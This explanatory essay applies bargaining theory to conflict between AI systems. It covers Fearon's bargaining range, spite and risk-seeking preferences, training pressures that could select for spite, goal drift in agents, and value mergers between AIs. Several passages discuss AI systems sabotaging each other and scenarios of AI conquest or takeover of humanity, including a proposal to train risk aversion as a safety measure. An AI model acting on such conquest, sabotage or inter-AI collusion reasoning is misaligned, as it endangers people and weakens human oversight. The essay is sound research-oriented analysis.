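# Bargaining or War Between AI Systems with Incompatible Goals

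## AI systems that want different things from the same resources

AI systems with different goals may need the same energy, matter or computing power. They can bargain over who gets it, or they can go to war through sabotage, cyberattack or physical force. Suppose two systems share a site with one power station, which delivers 100 units of electricity. System A's goal is to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible. System B refines metal to build as many telescopes as possible. Neither objects to the other's project, but a unit that goes to A's processors cannot go to B's furnaces, and either system could use all 100. A can break into the software that runs the furnaces, and B can cut A's cables. A fight would wreck a fifth of the station, and each system would have an even chance of getting the remaining 80 units while the loser got nothing.

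Two AI systems can come into conflict without either being malicious or defective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that AI agents which faithfully serve different people can conflict because those people's interests diverge.

### Basic terms

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent acts to maximize the expected value of that number. If each unit of electricity yields A one theorem, A's utility function could assign 50 to the outcome in which A gets 50 units. Such numbers exist only if the agent's preferences are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives the two usual conditions for fixed outcomes. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers x to y and y to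 z also prefers x to z. When both hold, one can assign a number U to each outcome so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y.

Those numbers give only an order, and war is a gamble. To compare gambles one needs *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

For A, the fight over the power station is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing this kind of probability-weighted average when its preferences over gambles meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that for any outcome of middling value, some gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good to the agent, so nothing matters infinitely more than everything else.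 Independence means that an agent that prefers gamble L to gamble M also prefers a coin toss between L and some third gamble to a coin toss between M and the same third gamble. Researchers now test language models against all four conditions, as in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026).

The theorem lets us choose any zero and unit for the scale, as with temperature. The numbers describe only how each system chooses, so a 40 for A and a 40 for B don't represent equal amounts of satisfaction.

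The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For A and B, it is an expected 40 units each. In a house sale, it is usually that the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the house.

*Deadweight loss* is value that no party receives because it is destroyed in a conflict or used up preparing for one. The 20 wrecked units are deadweight loss, and so is any electricity that A and B use to guard cables and software against each other.

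A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Splitting the resources evenly is a Pareto improvement over fighting, because each system gets a certain 50 units instead of an expected 40.

A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe its maker will carry out. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He can announce that he will go no higher, but a seller who knows what the house is worth to him has no reason to believe him. Suppose he makes an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him a total of more than $21,000, so he has good reason to refuse it, and the seller can verify this. Schelling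 noted that the commitment could still fail, because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet.

### Conflicting goals and zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one party gains the other loses, in every possible outcome. Two systems with incompatible goals are not necessarily playing one, as the power station example shows.

| Outcome | Units for A | Units for B | Total |
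|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Split that favours A | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Fight (expected) | 40 | 40 | 80 |

A and B have opposing interests in choosing between the two splits, because five more units for A means five fewer for B. But both do better under either split than they would by fighting, so they share an interest in keeping the station intact.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treated pure conflict as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination and otherwise perhaps not even in war. He therefore took "winning" to mean gaining on one's own scale of values, not relative to the adversary. A party can do that by accommodation. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalled that even John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, told him he had not grasped that a conflict could be non-zero-sum until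 he read the book. Strachey had known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but had thought they were separate things.

Goals can produce a zero-sum game. If B wanted A to prove as few theorems as possible, any outcome that was better for A would be worse for B, and the two would have nothing to negotiate. Goals that merely differ seldom do this. A is indifferent to telescopes, which gives it no reason either to harm B as an end in itself or to spare B.

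Hammond and colleagues sort interactions among AI agents by whether the agents' objectives are the same, different but overlapping, or completely opposed. They place the vast majority of real interactions in the middle group, which game theorists call mixed-motive. They define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that misses a Pareto improvement, meaning another possible outcome that would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. This definition includes lawsuits and exhausted fisheries as well as wars.

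Two AI systems can have goals of identical form without sharing an objective. For example, two copies of one system, each built to maximize its own computing power, are rivals. Systems that do share an objective can still fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Both models aimed to let emergency vehicles through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

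### Bargaining in the broad sense

Schelling used "bargaining" to mean more than haggling over a price. He applied it to any situation in which one party's ability to get what it wants depends heavily on what another party decides. His examples include wage talks, tariff negotiations, out-of-court settlements, the threat of nuclear retaliation, and a driver taking the right of way from a taxi. The parties can bargain without speaking. An army that occupies or evacuates a strategic hill is making a move in a negotiation, because the other side will interpret the move and adjust.

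On this view, threats are part of bargaining because they can influence the other side before anyone carries them out. Schelling observed that a successful workers' strike may be one that never takes place, and he thought something similar could be true of war.

Schelling distinguished two parts of any bargain. In the efficiency part, the parties look for arrangements that benefit both, as when an insurer and a car owner both prefer a cash payment to a repair. In the distributional part, more for one means less for the other. Suppose two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Both drivers badly want to avoid a crash, but that doesn't settle who backs up. Each will hold out as long as he expects the other to yield, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way. Similarly, A and B both prefer an even split to a fight, but that doesn't determine whether they split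 evenly or 55 to 45.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, applies Schelling's usage to AI systems. The disputes he considers range from algorithmic trading and litigation to diplomacy between national AI projects and norms for settling space. He lists the division of computing power, compensation for an AI system's labour, and the design of a later system that two parties train jointly among the things AI systems might bargain over. In his model, each side reports what it demands and what it will do if talks fail. It might attack or simply leave the resource alone, so the disagreement point depends on what the parties choose and need not be war.

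### How the question arose

The question came to AI from the study of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) observed that wars recur despite the losses they cause. He asked why two sides that both know fighting will bring them losses do not first agree on terms they both prefer. The gain a leader might expect from a war does not explain this, since a settlement could have delivered the same gain without the losses. Fearon's question has since produced a large formal literature. *Causes of War*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), surveys it.

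Discussion of AI systems began separately from work on wars between states. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In July 2008, Wei Dai suggested in *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, that two such systems might do better to combine into one than to trade. By September he had found a difficulty with this idea, described in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Together, the two lines of work raise the question of whether the causes that lead states into wars they would rather avoid apply to AI systems at all.

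AI systems might be better or worse than people at avoiding conflict. Hammond and colleagues note that advanced AI systems may be able to make kinds of commitments and allow kinds of inspection that people and governments cannot, though they add that most results on this are still theoretical. They also expect that delegating disputes to AI agents could make conflict faster and larger. Systems that solve the cooperation problems humans face may run into harder ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight among themselves.

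### What the analysis assumes

Most formal work on the subject simplifies heavily. Baliga and Sjöström assume two parties that each act as a single unit, a resource they can divide in any proportion, no misperceptions, and a war that harms both sides, is decided by a single random draw, and ends the game. Applying the argument to AI also requires several systems of comparable power, with persistent goals and the ability to reason about what others will do. Present systems meet each of these conditions only partly.

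Comparable power matters because a system that could take everything and lose almost nothing has little reason to offer a share. The issue hardly comes up in this form today, because companies decide how much computing power a model gets, and the assets that AI agents trade belong to people and firms. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues described interactions between groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, although such agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders.

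The assumption Schelling defended most carefully is that the parties reason strategically, each calculating its advantage from an explicit and consistent set of values. He granted that the resulting theory might be a good approximation or a caricature. He kept the assumption because it lets the analyst work out what a party would do by asking what would serve that party's ends. Language models can already model other agents to some degree, but experiments are needed to show whether they use that skill well enough for the theory to predict their behaviour.

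The evidence on goals is the most detailed, and it is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that the choices fitted a utility function, more closely in larger models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested that claim more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and in 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not always increase with size. The test is strict, since one small drop in how often a model chooses the better version counts as a failure,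 but failures this frequent are hard to reconcile with a settled utility function.

A model may rank outcomes consistently without acting on that ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then gave the models competitive writing tasks in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, both entries competed for funding for the same cause, but only one prompt urged the model to try hard. Judges preferred the entry written under that prompt 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it. The models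 also appear to have taken the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. Stated preferences of this kind are therefore weak evidence that a model would fight or make concessions for the outcome it prefers.

When an AI system bargains for a person instead of for itself, the person's preferences count. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to put numbers on what a person would want in flights, apartments and hotels. The models' answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An agent that relied on such numbers could turn down a deal that the person it represents would have liked.

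AI agents have become better at keeping to an assigned goal. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents an investment goal in a simulated stock market and found that every model they tested strayed from it to some extent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which kept to the goal of maximizing profit through 30 rounds of pressure to cut emissions instead. But when the newer models took over from an older one that had already drifted, several also strayed from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. A counterpart bargaining with such an agent could not safely assume that the agent would keep the same goal after they reached a deal.

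DiGiovanni's model does not require expected utility maximizers. The basic case against fighting holds if a system reliably prefers the deal on offer to the fight it would replace, even if the system is otherwise quite incoherent.

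## Why a settlement can leave both sides better off than war

### The bargaining range

Before asking why parties fight, Fearon proved that under fairly weak conditions some deal always exists that both would rather have than a war. Take a prize of size 1. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. In a war, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins, and both costs are greater than zero. If each party values a share at exactly its size, a war is worth this much to them:

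A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB = 1 − p − cB

A does better under the settlement when x is greater than p − cA. B does better when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer the settlement whenever

p − cA < x < p + cB

These shares make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war. (If A is almost certain to win, p + cB can exceed 1, and the range then stops at 1 because A cannot get more than everything.)

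In a variant of the power station example, A is the stronger side and would win a war over the 100 units with probability 0.6. Each side would also lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A will accept any settlement that gives it more than 50 units. B will accept any settlement that gives A less than 70, because B then keeps more than 30.

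| Outcome | Units for A | Units for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Settlement near A's limit | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Settlement at the odds of victory | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Settlement near B's limit | 68 | 32 | 100 |

All three settlements beat war for both sides.

The range exists even when one side expects to gain from attacking. Suppose A currently gets 30 of the 100 units and expects 50 from war, so an attack looks worthwhile. But B has 70 units now and expects only 30 from war, so it would rather hand over 30 units than fight. Fearon calls the avoidable loss in such a war *ex post* inefficiency.

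The costs in the formula are expressed as a share of the prize's value. If war still cost each side 10 units but the prize were 1,000 units, A would accept anything above 590 and B would concede up to 610. The range would then cover 2% of the prize instead of 20%. Two AI systems contesting a very large prize could therefore have little room for a deal relative to the prize, unless the damage from war grew with the stakes.

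### What each assumption does

Fearon's proof rests on three assumptions: agreed odds, parties that don't like to gamble, and a prize they can divide.

If the parties disagree about the odds, the range can vanish. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7. A still demands at least 50 units, but B now expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from war and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 110, so no division of 100 units can meet both. The range closes only when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by at least the total cost of war as a share of the prize. That takes an excess of 0.2 in this example, but only 0.02 if the prize is 1,000 units and the costs are the same. Fearon argued that rational parties with the same information would arrive at the same estimate, so they can disagree this way only because of private information, meaning facts about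 one's own strength or willingness to fight that the other side doesn't know. He added that rational parties know there is only one true probability, so they should realize that some deal is better for both than war, even if they can't tell which one.

Fearon assumes that each party is either risk-neutral or risk-averse. A risk-neutral party values a fifty-fifty chance of all or nothing as much as a certain half, while a risk-averse party prefers the certain half. The assumption rules out risk-seeking parties, which would prefer the gamble.

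Risk aversion widens the range. Suppose A and B both value a share x at √x, so that a quarter of the station is worth half as much to them as the whole. Winning is still worth 1, losing is still worth 0, and war still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, the same as 25 units, since √0.25 = 0.5. War is worth 0.3 to B, the same as 9 units, which would leave 91 for A. The range grows from 50–70 to 25–91. Even without the 0.1 loss from war, the range would be 36–84, because both sides would accept a smaller share than they would win on average to avoid the gamble.

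Divisibility lets the parties reach a point inside the range. If the whole station had to go to one side, A could get only 0 or 100 units, both outside the range of 50 to 70. Fearon doubted that many disputes are like this, since parties can usually pay compensation or draw lots. Drawing lots, however, works only if the loser honours the result.

### What a war between AI systems would cost

In *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay quoted in LessWrong's entry on mergers between AI systems, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a war between two AIs. One was built by humans and wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and the other was built by aliens and wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Each risks being wiped out, and both would spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could overrun it. The loser might also destroy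 what it cannot keep, in the extreme case by triggering vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy the universe.

For a risk-neutral party, expected winnings already account for the risk of losing. A's 0.4 chance of defeat reduces its expected winnings from 100 units to 60, so subtracting the risk again would count it twice. The risk lowers the value of war further if A would also lose things that were not in dispute, such as its other machines or its continued existence, or if A is risk-averse.

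Physical destruction is the simplest loss to work out. Suppose the fighting destroys a fifth of the station, as in the first version of the example, and causes no other loss. A would expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from war and B would expect 0.4 × 80 = 32, so the range for A's share in a settlement is 48 to 68 units. The range is still 20 units wide because war would still lose the two sides 20 units in total. It has moved slightly in B's favour because A, which is more likely to win, bears more of the expected damage.

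Arms spending widens the range only if a settlement would save it. The cost of weapons already built is a deadweight loss that no settlement can recover, so it gives the parties no reason to make peace now. Peace can also require military spending, which narrows the range. If the shares were yearly and the settlement held only while each side spent 5 units a year guarding against the other, A would need at least 55 units to match the value of war and B would concede no more than 65, so the range would be half its original size.

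A threat from outside can widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose a third system would overrun the winner one time in ten. War would then be worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 44 units to A and 26 to B, so the range would stretch from 44 to 74 units for A. A and B lose whatever the third system captures, even though it is not strictly a deadweight loss. This does not apply if there is no strong third party or if the winner would escape almost undamaged.

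Scorched-earth tactics can make war less valuable to one side without changing its value to the other. Suppose B could wreck half the station whenever it was about to lose. Victory would then bring A only 50 units, so war would be worth 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20 to A and the same as before to B. Both sides would prefer to war any deal that gave A between 20 and 70 units. This threat would make a deal easier to find and also let B hold out for a much larger share. But B would gain nothing by wrecking the station after it had already lost, so the threat works only if A believes B would carry it out anyway. Alexander does not estimate how much damage a losing superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) could do, and writes that nobody knows what such a system could manage.

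### Foreseeing the winner

Alexander also suggests that two superintelligent systems might both know before fighting who would win and how, which would make fighting redundant. A settlement can leave both sides better off without such foresight. If A and B agree that A would win with probability 0.6, both would prefer a settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 units to war, even though neither knows who would win. Knowing the winner would only change the terms. If both knew that A would win, war would be worth 90 units to A and −10 to B, so A would accept no less than 90, and B would do better to surrender everything than to fight.

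Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that the two predictions match. Fearon drew on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs about an uncertain event. But if one system conceals its weapons or a weakness in its defences, the two don't have the same information, and better reasoning can't reveal a fact for which the other has no evidence. A related theorem by Robert Aumann is more favourable to Alexander. Two agents cannot have common knowledge both that they are rational and that their estimates differ, so a known disagreement should lead them to revise. In a negotiation, though, each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply trust the other's stated estimate.

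Limited computation can be another obstacle to a settlement. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* includes the example of future AI civilizations whose willingness to fight depends on so many details that only simulations requiring a lot of computing power could predict it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) Fearon likewise noted that analysts who have the same facts but limited ability to handle complexity can disagree about how a war would go. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects differences in how AI systems and humans analyse information to contribute to conflict between them. Two AI systems built in different ways could have a milder version of that problem.

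Systems that agree on the odds may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Alexander's proposal accounts for this by considering only superintelligences that trust each other and agree on their chances. Foresight cannot make a promise binding, though it can remove disagreements that come from poor reasoning.

### Preferences that shrink the range

In the examples so far, each party cares only about its own share and regards war as a waste. Clifton discusses "conflict-prone preferences", which make an agent more willing to fight, such as spite, unforgivingness and risk-seeking.

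A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as gains. Let s be the weight it puts on them, so that with s = 0.5, a unit lost by B is worth half a unit to A. A's score for any outcome is its own units minus s times B's units. A prefers a settlement to war when

x − s(100 − x) > 50 − 30s, or x > (50 + 70s) / (1 + s)

If B is equally spiteful, the same steps show that it prefers the settlement when x < (70 + 50s) / (1 + s).

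| Weight on the other's losses (s) | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 66 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The range narrows because war's damage to one side partly compensates the other. With s = 0.5, A still loses 10 units in a war, but it gets 5 units of satisfaction from B's loss of 10. With s = 1, that satisfaction fully offsets A's own loss, and the game is zero-sum.

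Spite on only one side does less harm to the prospects of a deal. If A has a spite weight of 0.5 and B has no spite, A demands at least 56.7 units and B still concedes up to 70, so a deal remains possible, but the range has moved in A's favour. Only pure spite eliminates this range. If A cared only about minimizing B's total, it would reject any deal that left B with more than 30 units, and B would reject any deal that left it with less.

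An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Suppose A insists on 65 units and will otherwise fight forever. A flexible B would accept, because it would concede up to 70. But if B is equally unforgiving and insists on 45 for itself, the demands add up to 110 and they fight, even though they lose just as much by fighting as before. Clifton notes that two such agents behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, except that neither chose to make them.

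Risk-seeking can close the range even when only one side is risk-seeking. Suppose A values a share x at x², so half the station is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. War is still worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, but A now needs 70.7 units to match that, since 0.707² is about 0.5. B remains risk-neutral and concedes no more than 70. A therefore prefers war to any settlement B would accept, even though the same war would be wasteful if both were risk-neutral.

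Clifton considers it quite unlikely that an agent would lose nothing by its own standards from fighting. Milder preferences for conflict can still do damage because they narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A disagreement about the odds of winning or a broken promise can then more easily eliminate that range.

### Would AI systems be risk-seeking?

Early work on this question concerned conflict between AI systems and humans. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of winning. He proposed that whether such a system attacks depends mainly on whether it expects more utility from attacking or from cooperating. A lower chance of victory or a better offer of cooperation makes attacking less attractive. The same comparison applies when the opponent is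 another AI system.

Shulman argued in a later abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to be risk-averse about resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. In a talk on their joint work, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon illustrated this with AI systems that want as many copies of a certain genome as possible, up to a maximum. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, such a system prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of getting everything, but it prefers the 10% chance if reaching the maximum would take the whole universe.

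Salamon's most surprising case is a maximum far beyond what the known universe could hold. Such a system might bet everything on a tiny probability that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and doubling its territory would not double its chance of a discovery, so it might settle for a modest, secure share. This case supports Shulman's claim less strongly than the case of the low maximum does, because it depends on speculative physics and on an agent that takes probabilities as small as one in 10²⁰ seriously.

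*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, treats risk aversion as something developers should try to train into their systems. A risk-neutral AI that had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. The proposal contrasts it with an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This function rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1, so a few hundred dollars is worth almost as much to the AI as the universe. If it thought humans were 51% likely to keep a promise to pay, about $394 would outweigh the 50% chance of conquest. An AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million. For either AI, no payment is large enough if it thinks victory is more likely than payment.

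The proposal describes preferences to train for, and does not show that AI systems already have these preferences. The main danger it addresses is a system that values every additional unit of resources equally, which weakens any assumption that risk aversion will appear without training. More encouragingly, risk-neutral systems still have a bargaining range, so peace between them doesn't require the trained risk aversion that would make them cheap to pay.

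### How training could select for spite

Competition can reward a spiteful agent even though spite leaves it with fewer resources. Suppose developers train several systems and keep whichever finishes furthest ahead of its opponent. A settlement that gives A 55 units and B 45 puts A ahead by 10. War would bring them an expected 50 and 30, which puts A ahead by 20. A scores better by fighting, although it ends up with 5 fewer units on average. Rewarding the lead has the same effect as a spite weight of 1 in the table above, where there is no deal that both sides prefer to war.

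Clifton bases this concern on work in evolutionary game theory showing how natural selection can favour spite and aggression towards outsiders. He suggests that training could create similar pressures if it selects for performance relative to opponents. The pressure should be strongest with few competitors. In a contest among a hundred systems, A would pull ahead of B by fighting it but would fall behind the other ninety-eight.

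Unforgiving behaviour can also persist for a different reason. Clifton cites a bargaining model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi in which agents that stick to fixed demands survive as a stable part of a population if behaving more rationally has some disadvantage. These agents do well against flexible opponents but badly against each other, so they can persist without taking over.

AI systems could also develop conflict-prone preferences by misreading human behaviour. People in negotiations often make the "fixed-pie error", assuming that any gain for the other side is a loss for them. A system that learned its values from their choices could mistake this false belief for a wish to see the other side lose. Clifton presents these as ways training could go wrong, without evidence that it has produced spite in an actual system. He suggests finding and removing training environments that reward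 such preferences, as long as this doesn't make the systems less competitive.

### The causes of costly conflict

Clifton's taxonomy lists six possible causes of fighting that leaves every party worse off than some alternative. It divides them by whether the parties are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where each party's strategy is the best reply to the others'.

In equilibrium, the possible causes are:

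- Private information: one side cannot or will not reveal its strength or resolve, and the other takes a chance on fighting.
- Inability to commit: both would prefer a peaceful deal, but they cannot bind themselves to keep it.
- An indivisible prize: the parties cannot split what they want and have no way to assign it by lot.
- A bad equilibrium: a better stable outcome exists, but the parties have settled on a worse one.

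Outside equilibrium, they are:

- Miscoordination: each party tries for a peaceful outcome, but their strategies don't fit together.
- Fear of punishment for cooperating: a party avoids cooperative strategies because it thinks the other may punish them.

Clifton argues informally that only three things can make every equilibrium wasteful for agents that maximize expected utility: private information, an inability to commit, or an indivisible prize that they have no way to randomize over. For parties that know everything relevant about each other, he relies on a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues about conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the others have committed to. Agents that can make such commitments and share a random draw can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if every equilibrium is still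 wasteful, the agents must be unable to commit or to randomize. If they don't know everything relevant, private information can be the cause.

In the remaining cases, an efficient equilibrium exists but the parties miss it. They may have settled on a different equilibrium, or they may not be in equilibrium at all, because rational agents can misjudge what others will do. If each party's strategy could have led to an efficient outcome, the failure is miscoordination. If one party's strategy ruled out efficiency from the start, the only reason Clifton finds for an agent able to make conditional commitments to choose that strategy is fear of being punished for cooperating. He considers this implausible and a bad equilibrium unlikely, and his main discussion covers only private information, inability to commit and miscoordination.

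Fearon's list does not include miscoordination, because he assumes that parties find an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton's full list includes indivisible prizes, but if the parties have no way to divide the prize, compensate each other or randomize, no available outcome is better for both than fighting, so the war is not costly by his definition. He acknowledges this in a footnote.

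The claim that the list is complete also depends on the parties being rational. Two systems with the same evidence could still fight because they misjudge their chances of victory, a cause the list omits. Current language models rank outcomes inconsistently, so such mistakes may matter as much for early AI systems as the causes Clifton identifies.

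## Forms of settlement: dividing, trading and merging goals

So far A and B have divided a single resource, so more for one has meant less for the other. When there are several resources and A and B value them differently, the form of the settlement also affects how much they can gain in total. Suppose they share two power stations, X and Y, which each deliver 100 units of electricity. Station X is next to A's processors and station Y is next to B's furnaces, and sending electricity between the two sites wastes four-fifths of it. A therefore values a unit from X at 1 and a unit from Y at 0.2, and B values them the other way round.

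If they split both stations evenly, A gets 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.2 = 60, and so does B. If A takes all of X and B takes all of Y, each gets 100. In an evenly matched war that wrecked a fifth of both stations, the winner would get 80 × 1 + 80 × 0.2 = 96, so each side would get 48 on average.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 48 | 48 |
| Even split of both stations | 60 | 60 |
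| Even split followed by trade | 100 | 100 |
| Merger into one successor with equal weights | 100 | 100 |

If A and B start from the even split and A swaps its half of Y for B's half of X, they reach 100 each. A gives up electricity worth 10 to it and receives electricity worth 50. But they still have to agree on an exchange rate. A would trade at most 5 units of Y for a unit of X, and B would accept as little as 0.2. At 5 units of Y per unit of X, A would trade all 50 of its units of Y for 10 units of X and be no better off than before, while B would rise to 108.

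In a merger, A and B build a successor and hand everything over to it. If the successor maximizes the sum of their utilities, it sends electricity from X to the processors and electricity from Y to the furnaces, because each unit then adds 1 to the sum instead of 0.2. A and B don't have to agree on an exchange rate between the two supplies.

### Trade against merger

Dai's 2008 comparison started with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some worthwhile deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses from managers pursuing their own interests instead of the owners'.

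Dai argued that AI systems would face the usual costs of trade but could avoid permanent agency costs. Two systems could build a successor that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and they would need to verify this only once, while building it. In the two-station example, trade and merger lead to the same allocation, so the choice depends only on these overheads. If haggling and enforcement took 8 units from each side and designing the successor took 3, merger would leave each side with 97 units and trade would leave each with 92. If designing the successor took 20 units from each side, trade would be better.

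Minds that cannot merge might get the same result by modifying themselves. Dai suggested that the members of a group could all adopt one combined utility function while a trusted third party verified the change. He noted that this might stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party. In his account, mergers don't have that limit, and he thought a whole society of AI systems might voluntarily combine into one.

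Such a merger is also called a *values handshake*. In Scott Alexander's story, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI both know that the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6. They both rewrite themselves into a successor they have agreed on, which tries to fill the universe with a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander preferred this to a treaty that gives each side half the universe, because the successor could use each resource for whichever product it suited best and could present a united front to a third party.

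The first of these advantages is the gain from 60 to 100 in the table. A treaty that allows trade can achieve the same gain, so this is a reason to merge only when trade takes a lot of resources. It is likely to take more when circumstances keep changing. If A and B discovered a third power station, two separate systems would have to negotiate over it, while a successor could apply the weights it already had.

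In 2019 Dai claimed more broadly that AI systems would probably be able to coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than humans, for example by merging. One critic answered that a big obstacle to human cooperation is deciding how to split the gains, which AI systems would have to do as well. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger problem. Large companies suffer from shirking, infighting and red tape because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone stops. A successor with a single goal would have no internal rivals to police. The parties would still have to agree on its goal before building it, so merging helps more clearly with enforcement than with bargaining.

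### Harsanyi's theorem

The case for a weighted sum rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi first presented in 1955. It concerns a group of individuals and a moral observer who ranks outcomes on their behalf. In the version given by Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, all of them have utility functions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, and the observer respects a Pareto condition. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. In a merger, the successor takes the observer's place:

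W = wA × UA + wB × UB + c

Here UA and UB are the utilities of A and B, wA and wB are their weights, and c is a constant that does not affect the successor's choices.

*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018) describes a Pareto condition called Pareto indifference, under which the successor is indifferent between two options whenever A and B both are. This is enough to explain why W is a sum. Two options that give A the same utility and B the same utility must get the same score, so W can depend only on the pair (UA, UB). A coin toss between two options is worth the average of the two to A, to B and to the successor. The rule that turns UA and UB into W must therefore give the average of two pairs the average of their scores, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

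Pareto indifference alone would allow a negative weight, which would make the successor work against one of its makers. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* uses a stronger condition, *ex-ante* Pareto, under which a gamble that is at least as good as another for everyone, before the outcomes are known, must also be at least as good overall. Neither side then needs a negative weight.

A successor that departs from the weighted sum can make choices that both of its makers regret. Suppose the successor takes Alexander's 60–40 mix literally and counts only complete sets of 60% theorems and 40% telescopes. It must choose between a certain 30 theorems and 20 telescopes and a coin toss between 100 theorems and 100 telescopes. A and B both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 50 of what it values. The successor picks the certain outcome because neither result of the toss contains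 a complete set.

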